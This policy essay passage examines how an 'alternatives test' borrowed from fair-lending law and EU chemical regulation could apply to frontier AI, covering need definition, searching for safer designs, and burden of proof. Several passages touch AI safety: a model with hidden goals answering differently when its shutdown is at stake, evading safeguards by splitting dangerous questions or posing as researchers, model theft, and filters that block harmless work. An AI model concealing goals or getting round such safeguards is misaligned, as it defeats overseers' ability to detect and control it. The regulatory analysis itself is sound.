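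The hospital may have a better reason for wanting records to change immediately. Suppose the system finds a dangerous allergy in an old letter at night, and the nurses need to know before they give the next dose. The drafting model can't add the allergy to the record. But this reason covers only one kind of entry, so the developer could build a version that can add allergy warnings but can't change anything else. That version was not among the original three, and it becomes apparent only when the hospital breaks its need into parts and explains which part requires permission to write to the record.

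### Models with no single need

The company that trained the underlying model may never have thought about discharge summaries. It sells the same model to hospitals, banks, schools and software companies, which use it for thousands of purposes. It might therefore say it needs one model that can do everything its customers want. No specialised tool could meet that need, just as two separate water supplies could not meet the Corps' requirement for a single source.

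The reasoning in *Simmons* would count against this, because different customers do not have to use the same product. The chromium trioxide case also raises the concern that a developer could use a few customers' need for a dangerous feature to justify giving it to everyone.

A regulator could deal with both problems by asking about features instead of the whole model. The developer would group customers who need the same permission or ability at the same level of performance, as the Commission allows for chemical products, and then explain which groups need each risky feature. If only a few hospitals need the model to change records, the developer could make it read-only by default and enable writing for those hospitals. If only certain laboratories need detailed help with viruses, the developer could restrict that help to them.

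The main objection is that much of the value of a general-purpose model comes from uses its developer did not foresee, whereas a company that applies to use a chemical usually knows what it will do with it. If AI developers had to identify every use in advance, they would miss many good ones, and their customers would lose the chance to discover them. This is a strong argument against requiring a stated need for everything a model can do, but a much weaker one against requiring it only for the few features that could cause the worst harm, because customers could still experiment freely with the rest. A customer who discovered a valuable use for a restricted feature could also apply for access.

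Splitting customers into groups also will not help much where a developer cannot reliably restrict a dangerous ability. The regulator would then have to ask whether anyone needs a model with that ability at all. A developer can reliably withhold permission to change a hospital's records, because the hospital's computers control access to them. It is harder to withhold knowledge that the model already has, since people may find ways around the restrictions or steal the model.

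### Whether being the most capable can count as a need

A developer could answer that it needs the most capable model on the market. Upstart made a similar argument about accuracy. It said it could not tolerate the losses that some banks accept, because investors supplied the money for its loans and were very sensitive to the quality of its predictions. An AI company could say that its customers will switch to whichever model is best and investors will follow them.

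If a regulator accepted leading the market as the need, a less capable design could never qualify, however safe it was. Even under Thomas's opinion in *Busey*, an agency may not define its objective so narrowly that only one option can achieve it. In Kirsch and Rippy's terms, leading the market is the developer's purpose, while the need belongs to the people who will use the model.

A need defined as having the most capable model would also depend on what competitors do. Suppose the hospital's drafting model produces good summaries, and then another company releases a more capable model. The first model still meets the hospital's need, but its developer no longer has the most capable one.

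A better argument for capability is that a stronger model may do things a weaker one cannot. The Upstart experiment, where a gap of 8.9 points shrank to 0.4, offers little evidence on this because both models could already predict loan defaults. A more capable AI model might find a drug that its predecessor would have missed. But the developer can then define the need as finding the drug, and a regulator can look for safer ways to meet it. A weaker model with specialised tools might succeed, or the developer could give the stronger model only to the researchers who need it.

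A developer might appeal to national defence instead. Under the Commission's essential-use criteria, defence and scientific research count as critical to society, but there must generally be a direct link between the use and the need. This argument could justify supplying a model to a defence ministry, but not selling the same model to the public.

Developers could also argue that they need the most advanced models for safety research, one of the reasons Anthropic gave for not pausing alone. That could justify building and studying such a model inside the company. To justify selling it as well, the developer would probably have to argue that the research depends on the income. Its need would then be to raise money, and a regulator could ask whether selling a less capable model would raise enough.

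## Whether a less risky design can be found and compared

Even when everyone agrees on the need, someone has to find a safer design and show that it is safer. This is easiest in lending and hiring, where a single number measures the harm. Researchers have still had difficulties there, and most of these are worse for frontier AI.

### Good scores on past data are not enough

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, asked how a court should decide whether a proposed model counts as a less discriminatory alternative. A court could measure the model's accuracy and disparity, but it would have to use different data for each. Checking a lending model's accuracy requires knowing who repaid, and a lender learns this only about people who received loans, often years later. The court would therefore check accuracy on the older data the lender used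 to build its model, but could check disparity on the people who have applied since.

Their Proposition 1 shows why this fails. As long as no two applicants are identical, some decision rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data. Their example is a rule that approves only those who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. This rule would score better than any real model on these two measures, even though no lender could stay in business using it.

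A judge would reject something so silly, but it is hard to distinguish clearly from ordinary machine learning. A "nearest neighbour" model, which copies the outcome of the most similar past applicant, also scores perfectly on the data it learned from, because each applicant's closest match in that data is their own record. A claimant can therefore nearly always produce a model that beats the lender's on the data before the court.

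Developers normally solve this problem by testing a model on data they held back during training, but in a lawsuit no such data is left. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative as a model that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the original on new applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. Applying this definition takes judgment as well as measurement. If a claimant offers a huge neural network to replace a lender's simple formula, for example, the court should suspect that the network has memorised the data.

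A less risky design may also become apparent only after release. A lender might choose between two models that look equally fair, and find after a year of applications that the other one would have been fairer. The lender did nothing wrong, but it should probably switch. Laufer and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. A law could base its judgment of the lender's past conduct on the evidence available to the lender at release, and the lender's future obligations on the newer evidence, much as authorisations under REACH are reviewed after some years.

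### How much room there is for improvement

Lenders often argue that a fairer model must be less accurate. To test this, Laufer and colleagues worked out which combinations are possible. They measure a model's usefulness, U, as the share of good borrowers it approves (TPR) minus the share of defaulters it approves (FPR), with a weight λ for the cost of a bad loan:

U = TPR − λ × FPR

If one group repays more often than another, a perfectly accurate model approves more of that group, so fairness and accuracy do conflict at the very top. Below a certain threshold they don't have to. Some decision rule then approves both groups at the same rate and is at least as useful as the lender's model. The threshold is:

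U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of each group that would repay.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay, and λ is 1, which makes the threshold 0.8. A model that approves 85% of good borrowers and 20% of defaulters scores 0.65, so an equally useful rule with no gap exists. A model that approves 98% of good borrowers and 5% of defaulters scores 0.93, and every equally useful rule has a gap of at least 13 percentage points.

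Black and colleagues had already accepted that an accurate model leaves few errors to redistribute, and this formula shows how accurate a model must be before that limit applies. Laufer and colleagues think few real models are that accurate. Their theorem refutes a lender's claim that no better rule is mathematically possible, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one, because the rule might require knowing in advance who will repay.

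### What happens when a company searches

Finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Suppose a lender groups applicants into types who share the same characteristics, then chooses which types to approve. Approving a type changes the lender's usefulness score and raises or lowers the gap between the groups. The task is to choose types whose effects on the gap cancel out without making the rule less useful. With 30 types there are about a billion possible choices, and each extra type doubles the number.

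This gives lenders only a weak excuse. Laufer and colleagues describe a much faster method that comes close to the best answer, and it usually found an alternative in small simulated problems. If the law ignored tiny improvements, a close answer would be good enough. But the method assumes the lender knows the whole population's characteristics and chances of repaying, which no real lender does.

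They also tried a very simple search on two public datasets. Adult covers 32,561 Americans from the 1994 census, and the models predicted who earned more than $50,000. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. In both, they measured the disparity between men and women. For each method, they trained 10,000 versions of a model, changing only the random sample of training data or the random seed used in training. They then drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data and checked it on another. They repeated the draw, selection and check 2,000 times.

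| Data and type of model | Change in the gap, in percentage points | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Adult, random forest, new samples | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| Adult, random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 |
| German Credit, all four searches | −1.4 to +0.2 (not significant) | −0.006 to +0.003 (not significant) |

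Even this crude search reduced the gap every time on the Adult data, and the random forests also became more useful. It produced no reliable improvement on the German data, partly because the dataset is small and the gap was already tiny.

The search often failed to pick the fairest model it had trained. With random forests and new samples on the Adult data, its pick was the fairest of the 100 on fresh data only 37% of the time. On the German data the figure was about 1%, no better than picking at random. An honest company will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies for this. Rejecting a safer design is good evidence of fault only if the company had reason to think it was safer.

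### When a company can stop

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for ending the search. The expected gain from training one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. After t models, the company can be 95% confident that this chance is no more than:

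1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

That comes to about 11% after 60 models and 1% after 1,000. A cautious company can assume that a better model would eliminate the gap. If its best model has a gap of 5 points, training one more model would reduce the gap by at most about 0.6 points on average after 60 models, or 0.05 points after 1,000. The company stops when that reduction is worth less than the cost of training.

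In their experiments, the real gains tapered off sooner. After about 60 models, each new one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent. They trained about 4 million models for an estimated $165, but they trained each one on a sample of at most 3,000 people. A lender may use millions of records, so both the costs and the gains could be quite different. Some lenders already search on a large scale. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few interviewees described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1–2%.

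The stopping rule covers only repeated training of the same kind. A company that has followed it may still do better with different data, a different prediction target or no algorithm at all.

### Searching by optimisation

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can sometimes prove that no better model exists, which retraining at random can never do. The method considers only linear models, which add up an applicant's characteristics with a weight for each. A solver looks for the weights that give the smallest gap between groups in how often the model refuses people who would have repaid. Overall, the alternative must not refuse a larger share of people who would have repaid, or approve a larger share of defaulters, than the baseline model does.

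As it runs, the solver records the smallest gap found so far and a lower limit on the gap any linear model could achieve. The search ends when the two are equal, which proves that no linear model can have a smaller gap. The proof applies only to linear models and to that set of data, so a lender couldn't use it to rule out every alternative.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two types of baseline model and three sets of lending conditions. In 14 audits, the solver proved within the one-hour limit that it had found the best linear model. The gap was still smaller on fresh data in 15 of the 18.

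The alternatives did much worse at meeting the lender's need. On fresh data from two of the three datasets, every alternative approved a larger share of defaulters than the baseline. In one audit of the German data, the baseline approved 34% of defaulters and the alternative approved 62%, although it had stayed within the limit on the 200 people used for the search. A lender could fairly refuse such a model. Gillis and colleagues treat the alternative as a reason for the lender to build a better model, and don't ask the lender to adopt it.

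Outsiders may also lack the company's model and most of its data. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose training as few as seven small models and using them to estimate a curve showing the best accuracy available at each level of disparity. A formula then predicts the curve for models as large as the company's. If the company's model falls well short of that curve, a better one probably exists. The claimant would need test data, a small sample of the training data and estimates of the size of the company's model and its training set. So far, Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on synthetic data.

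### Making a design look safer than it is

Anyone who tests many models can report only the most flattering result. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this d-hacking, after p-hacking, where researchers reanalyse their data until something looks significant. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data ten times each, splitting the data differently into training and test sets each time. Logistic regression was the least fair, with an average gap of 20 percentage points against 9 to 11 for the others. But on one of the ten splits its gap was under 7 points, and it looked like the fairest of the four. A company that reported only that split could mislead a regulator with accurate figures.

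A model can also stop being fair when it is used on different people. When Black, Gillis and Hall trained a model on one part of Boston and used it in another, the fairness gap rose from 9 points to 31. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) found that evaluating the same model in different ways could also produce very different fairness scores.

Companies can reduce these problems by averaging over many splits, testing on several populations, recording every analysis and announcing their tests in advance. Under an alternatives test, regulators should also check whether a developer that wants to keep its baseline design has chosen the tests on which the alternative looks worst.

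### Rare harms of several kinds

All these methods depend on harms showing up in ordinary data, so they work poorly for rare, severe harms. For example, a frontier model might help someone build a weapon once in many millions of conversations.

Suppose one agent fails seriously once in 10,000 tasks and a safer version fails once in 100,000. If a developer tried each on 10,000 tasks, there would be about a one-in-three chance that neither failed and the two looked the same. After n independent trials without a failure, a design's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even that result would apply only if the trials resembled real use, and attackers deliberately look for situations that nobody tested.

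The stopping rule would not apply directly either, because a frontier developer would mostly vary the settings and safeguards around one trained model. Engineers choose these deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

Frontier AI can also cause several kinds of harm, and there is no agreed way to weigh a lower risk of hacking against a higher risk of losing control. A comparison can avoid this weighing if one design is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies a similar condition to lending, where an alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these measures. It also provides a statistical test for whether such an alternative exists.

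A developer can make some comparisons without measurement, such as whether the bug-fixing agent is less risky when disconnected from the internet. But engineers frustrated by the restriction might copy files by hand and create new risks, so the developer still has to watch how people use the safer version.

### The same model with stronger safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The company began this arrangement in June with version 5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, Mythos 5 lacked some of Fable's restrictions and went only to a small group of partners.

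This is close to an ideal case for an alternatives test. The baseline design would be Mythos for everyone, and the alternative would be Fable for the public with Mythos for approved organisations. Both designs use the same model, so any difference in risk comes from the safeguards and the access rules.

A regulator could measure that difference by giving equally skilled teams the same time and money to get dangerous help from each product, and counting how many succeeded. Some teams would split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. Others would pose as researchers and apply for access to Mythos. The regulator would also have to consider the risks that Fable does not reduce. A thief who stole the underlying model would have it without the safeguards, and filters for biology and hacking were not designed to stop a model from pursuing goals of its own.

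Fable should be as useful as Mythos outside the restricted subjects, except where its safeguards block harmless requests. For example, if 100 of every 10 million requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. A fair test would therefore give both products the same large sample of ordinary work, including plenty of legitimate biology and security research.

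The public record contains some evidence on usefulness. Anthropic announced on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page that a change to the biology safeguards of the earlier Fable 5 "substantially reduces false positives", so the original safeguards must have blocked a good deal of harmless work. A filter can make fewer of these mistakes by recognising danger better or simply by being more lenient. To tell which, a regulator would need to know how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change.

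Evidence of lower risk is harder to interpret. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, then released a public version less than three months later. The safeguards may have improved quickly, but the release alone doesn't show whether they improved enough.

Anthropic also recommends a less capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most coding and knowledge tasks. When a developer makes such a recommendation, a regulator has little need for an experiment to show that the weaker model would meet most of the customers' needs. Whether that model is also less risky depends partly on its safeguards.

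### A different kind of system

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes an entirely different design called "Scientist AI". Today's agents choose actions to reach a goal, whereas a Scientist AI would only try to explain what it observes and answer questions. Its world model would generate theories that could account for the data. Another part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, giving less certain answers when plausible theories disagreed.

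A Scientist AI asked about a software bug could estimate the chance that a certain fix would work, but an engineer would have to install the fix. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough.

To show that the proposal reduces the risk of losing control, as intended, researchers would need evidence that the system has no hidden goals. They could ask it the same factual question in two settings, one where the answer affects whether its developers shut it down and one where it doesn't, and check that it gives the same probability in both. They would also have to find out how easily someone could turn it into an agent, for example with a simple program that repeatedly queries the system for the command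 most likely to make money and then runs that command.

A Scientist AI might offer no protection against misuse. A system that can accurately predict which drugs will work could also predict which changes would make a virus more dangerous. It would still need filters and limits on access. A regulator could not call it safer overall just because it was less likely to escape control.

Testing the usefulness of a non-agentic design would mean giving it and an agent the same problems and counting the human time each required. The design might match an agent at suggesting experiments, since scientists do the laboratory work either way. It would do badly at jobs made up of hundreds of small actions, such as repairing software overnight. The result therefore depends heavily on how the developer has defined the need.

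The case for Scientist AI so far rests mainly on argument, since the 2025 paper sets out a design and a research plan but no test results from a working system. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to develop the idea. A law that counts only designs a developer could feasibly adopt would not yet force anyone to choose a Scientist AI over a frontier agent, but it could require developers to reconsider once a working version existed.

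### When the substitute is no better

Regulators of chemicals worry about regrettable substitution, the replacement of a known hazard with something that later proves at least as harmful. Bisphenol A (BPA) is the standard example. Manufacturers used it in hard plastics, the linings of food cans and the heat-sensitive paper of shop receipts. It can imitate the hormone oestrogen, and the European Union has restricted it in receipt paper since January 2020.

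Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), which has a similar structure to BPA. That similarity helps explain both why BPS could do the same job and why it affects the body in similar ways. Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies of BPS and another substitute in 2015 and concluded that both were about as hormonally active as BPA. In January 2023 the EU added BPS to its list of substances of very high concern. There were signs of this problem before the restriction on BPA took effect, but the restriction didn't cover closely related chemicals.

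Something similar could happen in AI if a developer withdrew a model with a dangerous flaw and replaced it with another trained on much the same data by the same methods. The new model might share the flaw in a form that the old tests didn't detect. A regulator should therefore ask what caused the problem and whether the replacement removes that cause.

An unfamiliar design can also look safer because people have tested it less. Suppose the current agent has failed 3 times in 30,000 trials, while a new one has passed all 300 of its trials. The new agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, about 100 times the rate observed for the old one. A developer that switched to the new agent because it had no recorded failures might be making its product much more dangerous.

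The opposite mistake is to assume the worst about every new design. An established product has a long record simply because people have used it, so a rule that always preferred the better-documented option would protect that product indefinitely. It would be fairer to give both agents the same number of trials and try equally hard to make each one fail. If the new agent did well, the developer could introduce it gradually, starting with customers who could undo its mistakes.

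## Who must prove it, and what happens when the evidence is uncertain

Tests of a safer design will often be inconclusive, so a law needs a rule about who loses when nobody can tell whether the design would work. Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. The party with the burden of production must present some evidence. The party with the burden of persuasion must convince the judge or regulator, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. American courts and lawmakers have moved these burdens between employers and workers for decades, while the EU's courts have placed them firmly on companies that want to use hazardous chemicals.

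### Employers, workers and the changing burden

A few months after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court put the burden on the employer in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a case about seniority rules at a tobacco company. The court held that an employer had to show there were "no acceptable alternative policies or practices" that would serve its purpose better, or equally well with less racial impact. If the evidence didn't settle the question, the employer would lose. Black and colleagues report that three other appeals courts had adopted this rule by 1974. The *Lorillard* court also refused to let employers keep a discriminatory practice just to save administrative costs.

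In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court let workers respond to an employer's defense of its test by showing that a less discriminatory test would also meet the employer's needs. The Court said this would be evidence that the employer was using its own test as a "pretext" for discrimination. Under *Lorillard*, a better option made the employer's practice unnecessary, whatever the employer's motives. The pretext theory would suit AI badly, because a developer can choose a dangerous design out of haste without hiding anything.

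*Albemarle* did not overrule *Lorillard*, and both approaches remained in use. In 1978 four federal agencies issued guidelines that required employers to make a reasonable search for alternatives when validating a test, 46 years before Black and colleagues proposed a similar duty for algorithms. But the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights summarised the pre-1989 law as requiring the employer to prove that the practice was necessary and the worker to prove that an alternative existed.

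The Supreme Court made both steps harder for workers in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about hiring at Alaskan salmon canneries. It held, five to four, that the employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. If they couldn't, they could still offer an alternative, but it had to meet the strict "equally effective" standard. The majority also told judges to be careful about ordering an employer to adopt a worker's alternative, because employers know more than judges about running a business.

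Congress undid much of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. According to the text in Open Casebook, an online law textbook, one of the Act's purposes was to restore the idea of business necessity from *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Employers again had to prove that a practice was necessary. Workers still had to prove an alternative, as the law stood the day before *Wards Cove* was decided.

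Black and colleagues point out that that law was unclear. The Supreme Court had decided only a handful of disparate impact cases by then, and none of them settled what an alternative had to achieve. Even after 1991, some courts went back to the older approach. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), a case about a strength test for job applicants, an appeals court put the burden on the employer to show that other measures could not produce the same result. Credit regulators were also inconsistent. In December 1994 the Federal Reserve Board proposed that lenders could justify some credit-scoring systems only if no less discriminatory alternative was available, but it dropped the idea six months later after commenters objected to its standards of proof.

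Doubt about alternatives can also hurt an employer that tries to do better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out firefighters' promotion exam results because of a large racial gap in the scores. The Supreme Court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case, for instance because it had refused an "equally valid, less discriminatory alternative". A suspicion that a better exam existed was not enough. AI developers have more freedom to act on such a suspicion, since customers generally have no right to the riskier version of a product.

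A legislature writing an alternatives test for AI could avoid repeating much of this history by stating who must prove that a safer design exists, or that none does, and how strong the proof must be.

### The lead chromates case

The EU's courts have given a much clearer answer in a dispute over two pigments, lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red. Manufacturers used these bright, durable pigments in paint for bridges, signs and road markings. Both can cause cancer and harm reproduction, and since May 2015 companies have needed an authorisation under REACH to sell or use them. DCC Maastricht, a pigment supplier, applied for authorisation for six uses of each.

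During the public consultation, one respondent submitted evidence suggesting that, under certain conditions, substitutes for all the uses were on the EU market. Two member states and Norway said that nobody in their countries used the pigments in paint for yellow road markings, and one of the member states had banned the practice 20 years earlier. The European Commission granted the authorisation anyway in September 2016, after 23 member states voted in favour, three voted against and two abstained.

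The authorisation allowed customers to use the pigments only where no other substance could achieve the performance they needed. Oddly, their deadline for sending detailed proof of this to the European Chemicals Agency was June 2017, more than nine months after the Commission gave its permission.

Sweden sued over the authorisation of lead chromate pigments. Nobody in Sweden had used the pigments for 30 years, according to *EU tribunal deems lead chromates authorisation illegal*, an article by the environmental law charity ClientEarth. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) also argues that companies should benefit commercially from replacing hazardous substances before others do.

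In March 2019 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the authorisation (Case T-837/16). It held that if it remains uncertain whether alternatives exist, the applicant has not met its burden of proof and must be refused authorisation. ClientEarth's *A Fresh Coat of Paint on the Analysis of Alternatives*, a guide to the ruling written with ChemSec, stresses that neither officials nor outsiders have to prove that an alternative exists.

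The Commission appealed, although by then it accepted that substitutes were on the market and that the applicant had to prove there was no viable alternative. It argued that none of the substitutes performed as well as the pigments and that it was free to treat any loss of performance as a failure. It also complained that the General Court had set an impossible standard, because new information can overturn any scientific assessment.

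The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected these arguments in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). It explained that an applicant does not need absolute certainty, and that the Commission may grant an authorisation if it has checked enough reliable evidence and the remaining uncertainties are negligible. But the Commission's own decision showed much larger doubts. Telling customers to use the pigments only where necessary only repeated the general rule in REACH. Asking them for proof later showed that the Commission had not finished assessing the alternatives, which it had to do before authorising the pigments.

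The Court added that refusing to accept any loss of performance would be unlawful, because it would tend to prevent the replacement that REACH is meant to encourage. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not reject a safer agent merely because it completed slightly fewer tasks.

The Court of Justice also kept the unlawful decision in effect until the Commission made a new one, because annulment alone would have let DCC sell the pigments without the authorisation's yearly limits of 2,100 tonnes of yellow and 900 tonnes of red. REACH lets a company that applied in time keep selling until the Commission decides, but the General Court had assumed that annulment would stop DCC's sales. DCC could therefore still sell the pigments for four of the six uses while it waited, even though it had failed to prove its case.

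An AI law would need its own rule for that waiting period. If a developer can keep selling an existing agent until the regulator decides, every delay helps the developer, even though it has the burden of proof. If the developer has to stop selling, a slow regulator can keep a good system off the market without finding anything wrong with it.

Officials can also soften a strict rule when they apply it. The European Environmental Bureau's *Court of Justice* (2019), a campaign group's account of the first ruling, counted 185 authorisations and no refusals. In a statement published by IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic pollution, Frida Hök of ChemSec said that officials had assumed a company would apply only if it had no suitable alternative. If so, they gave applicants the benefit of the doubt, although REACH puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

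ClientEarth's *Lead Chromate case and SEAC* (2021) complains that, even after the appeal, the committee that advises the Commission on alternatives still tended to respond to doubt by recommending a shorter authorisation instead of a refusal. In one case, the committee noted that a company might never find a workable substitute for MOCA, a chemical used to harden polyurethane, but did not say how much this mattered. These are campaigners' accounts, but Keller and Heckman, a law firm that writes for companies, also reads the rulings to mean that the Commission cannot make up for a flawed application by shortening the review period.

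### Substitution plans

An alternative that works well for most companies may still not be feasible for the applicant. Suppose every other paint maker has switched to a safer pigment, but one small firm would have to replace its machinery first. The General Court held that the Commission does not necessarily have to refuse an applicant in that position.

According to the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), officials and the applicant first determine whether a suitable alternative is available in general. The alternative must be safer, and technically and economically feasible in the EU. Suppliers must be able to make enough of it and sell it lawfully. A substance that works only in a laboratory or is still under development, even at an advanced stage, doesn't count.

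If such an alternative exists, the applicant must show that it is not feasible for the company or its customers. The applicant can then still get an authorisation if the benefits outweigh the risk and it submits a substitution plan, which is a commitment to replace the substance, with a list of actions and a timetable. The applicant must justify the timing and say what might go wrong. No plan is needed if no suitable alternative is available in general.

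This would translate fairly easily to AI. Suppose most companies that sell bug-fixing agents already run them on a copy of the customer's code, but one small developer built its product around direct access to the original. It tells the regulator that a redesign would take nine months. The regulator could let it keep selling if it promised to test a version that works on a copy within three months, move half its customers to that version within six and move the rest within nine. The developer would get more time to adopt a safeguard that larger companies already use, but not a permanent exemption.

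The Commission's criteria would also stop a challenger from relying on a design that exists only on paper, such as Bengio's Scientist AI.

But AI development is fast enough that a developer could replace the product within nine months, file a new application and ask for another nine months. A regulator could prevent this by attaching the plan to the risky feature, in this case direct access to the code, so that the deadline applies to every later version.

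### A safer design that would probably work

Suppose a developer wants to release an agent with full internet access. It has also built a safer version that can reach only approved sites. After all the tests, the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the safer version would meet the need. A group of customers asks the regulator to stop the release.

| Rule | If proof means "more likely than not" | If proof means "at least 80% likely" |
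|---|---|---|
| Developer must prove that no safer design would work | Regulator stops the release | Regulator stops the release |
| Challenger must prove that a safer design would work | Regulator stops the release | Release goes ahead |
| Developer must only publish its analysis | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |

Under the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", who bears the burden matters only if the evidence is evenly balanced. Otherwise, the first two rules give the same answer. If a less risky design is 60% likely to work, for example, the challenger can prove that it would work, and the developer can't prove that it would fail.

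Who has the burden of proof matters far more when the standard is demanding. If proof requires an 80% probability that a claim is true, whoever has the burden loses whenever the probability is between 20% and 80%, a range that probably covers many arguments about new AI designs. Under the lead chromates rulings, an applicant may leave only negligible uncertainty, so a developer whose case fell in that range would fail by a wide margin.

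The table also assumes that everyone has the same evidence. Customers who have never seen the developer's tests might be able to show only a 30% chance that the safer version works. They would then lose even under the ordinary standard, although the developer's files would have proved them right. A legislature could correct this by making the developer hand over its tests, while leaving the challenger with the burden of convincing the regulator.

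How sure the regulator should be depends on which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a safer design would work. Let *B* be the cost of blocking a useful system when no safer one was possible, and *R* the avoidable harm from releasing the riskier system when a safer one would have worked. On average, blocking costs (1 − *p*) × *B* and releasing costs *p* × *R*, so blocking is better when:

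*p* > *B* / (*B* + *R*)

If a wrongful release and a wrongful block are equally bad, the threshold for blocking a design is a 50% chance that a safer one would meet the same need. If a wrongful release is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and the developer should have to show that a safer design is at least 90% likely to fail. If a wrongful block is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%, and the challenger should carry most of the burden of proof.

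This is a good reason to put a heavy burden of proof on developers when a feature could cause irreversible harm, and on challengers when the product is ordinary. Nobody can reliably estimate *R* for a pandemic, but people who disagree about the estimate may still agree that *R* is many times larger than *B*.

### Secrecy, expertise and the reason not to look

Outsiders rarely know which designs a laboratory rejected. REACH partly addresses this problem by holding a public consultation that is open to the applicant's competitors. A competitor knows what its own product can do and stands to gain if it convinces the regulator. ClientEarth argues that commenters only have to raise serious doubts, which the applicant must then answer, and don't have to supply a full analysis or prove that their alternative works.

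An AI company with a safer agent could comment in the same way on a competitor's application. Such comments would help less if every company used the same risky design, or if the commenting company had to reveal a trade secret to make its point.

Regulators also have to understand the evidence they receive. According to ClientEarth's account of the first lead chromates ruling, the advisory committee has to reason at a scientific level and cannot just list what each side said. Putting the burden on the developer makes the regulator's job easier, because it can refuse permission without inventing a better system. But it still has to recognise a bad argument. If it can't tell whether a developer tested the alternative fairly, it may end up trusting every application or distrusting them all.

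The majority in *Wards Cove* thought judges' lack of expertise was a reason to defer to employers. For frontier AI, the same reasoning would leave the decision to the company that profits from the release. That seems a poor solution when the government could hire its own experts or pay outside specialists for advice.

The burden of proof also affects whether anyone looks for a safer design. If a challenger has to prove that one exists, the developer has a reason not to run experiments that could become evidence against it. Under the lead chromates rulings, an applicant gains less from ignorance, because the uncertainty left by an unexamined alternative counts against the applicant. But a developer could still test the safer version half-heartedly and report the poor result, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

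### What embedded assessors could check

Someone working inside the company would have a better chance. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

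If that scope covered design decisions, an assessor could read the record of designs the company had tried and see whether its published comparison left any out. The assessor could also find out how much effort went into each design. If engineers spent six months improving the agent with full internet access and two days on the restricted version, the restricted version's low score would be very weak evidence against that design. The assessor could also rerun some tests with tasks and settings the company had not chosen.

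Assessors could not do everything an alternatives test requires, because they have no authority to decide which need counts or to make a company build a design it never tried. Companies also have some control over what assessors publish. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A company could easily treat the details of a rejected design as confidential. A law could let the regulator see the full report, even if the public saw a shorter one.

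### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals from members of Congress to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Under such a system, a model stays off the market until officials are satisfied, so in practice the developer has to do much of the persuading. If the government can block a model but its approval isn't required, the release goes ahead unless officials act, so they have to do more of the persuading. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which could make it harder for officials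 to show that a developer had fallen short.

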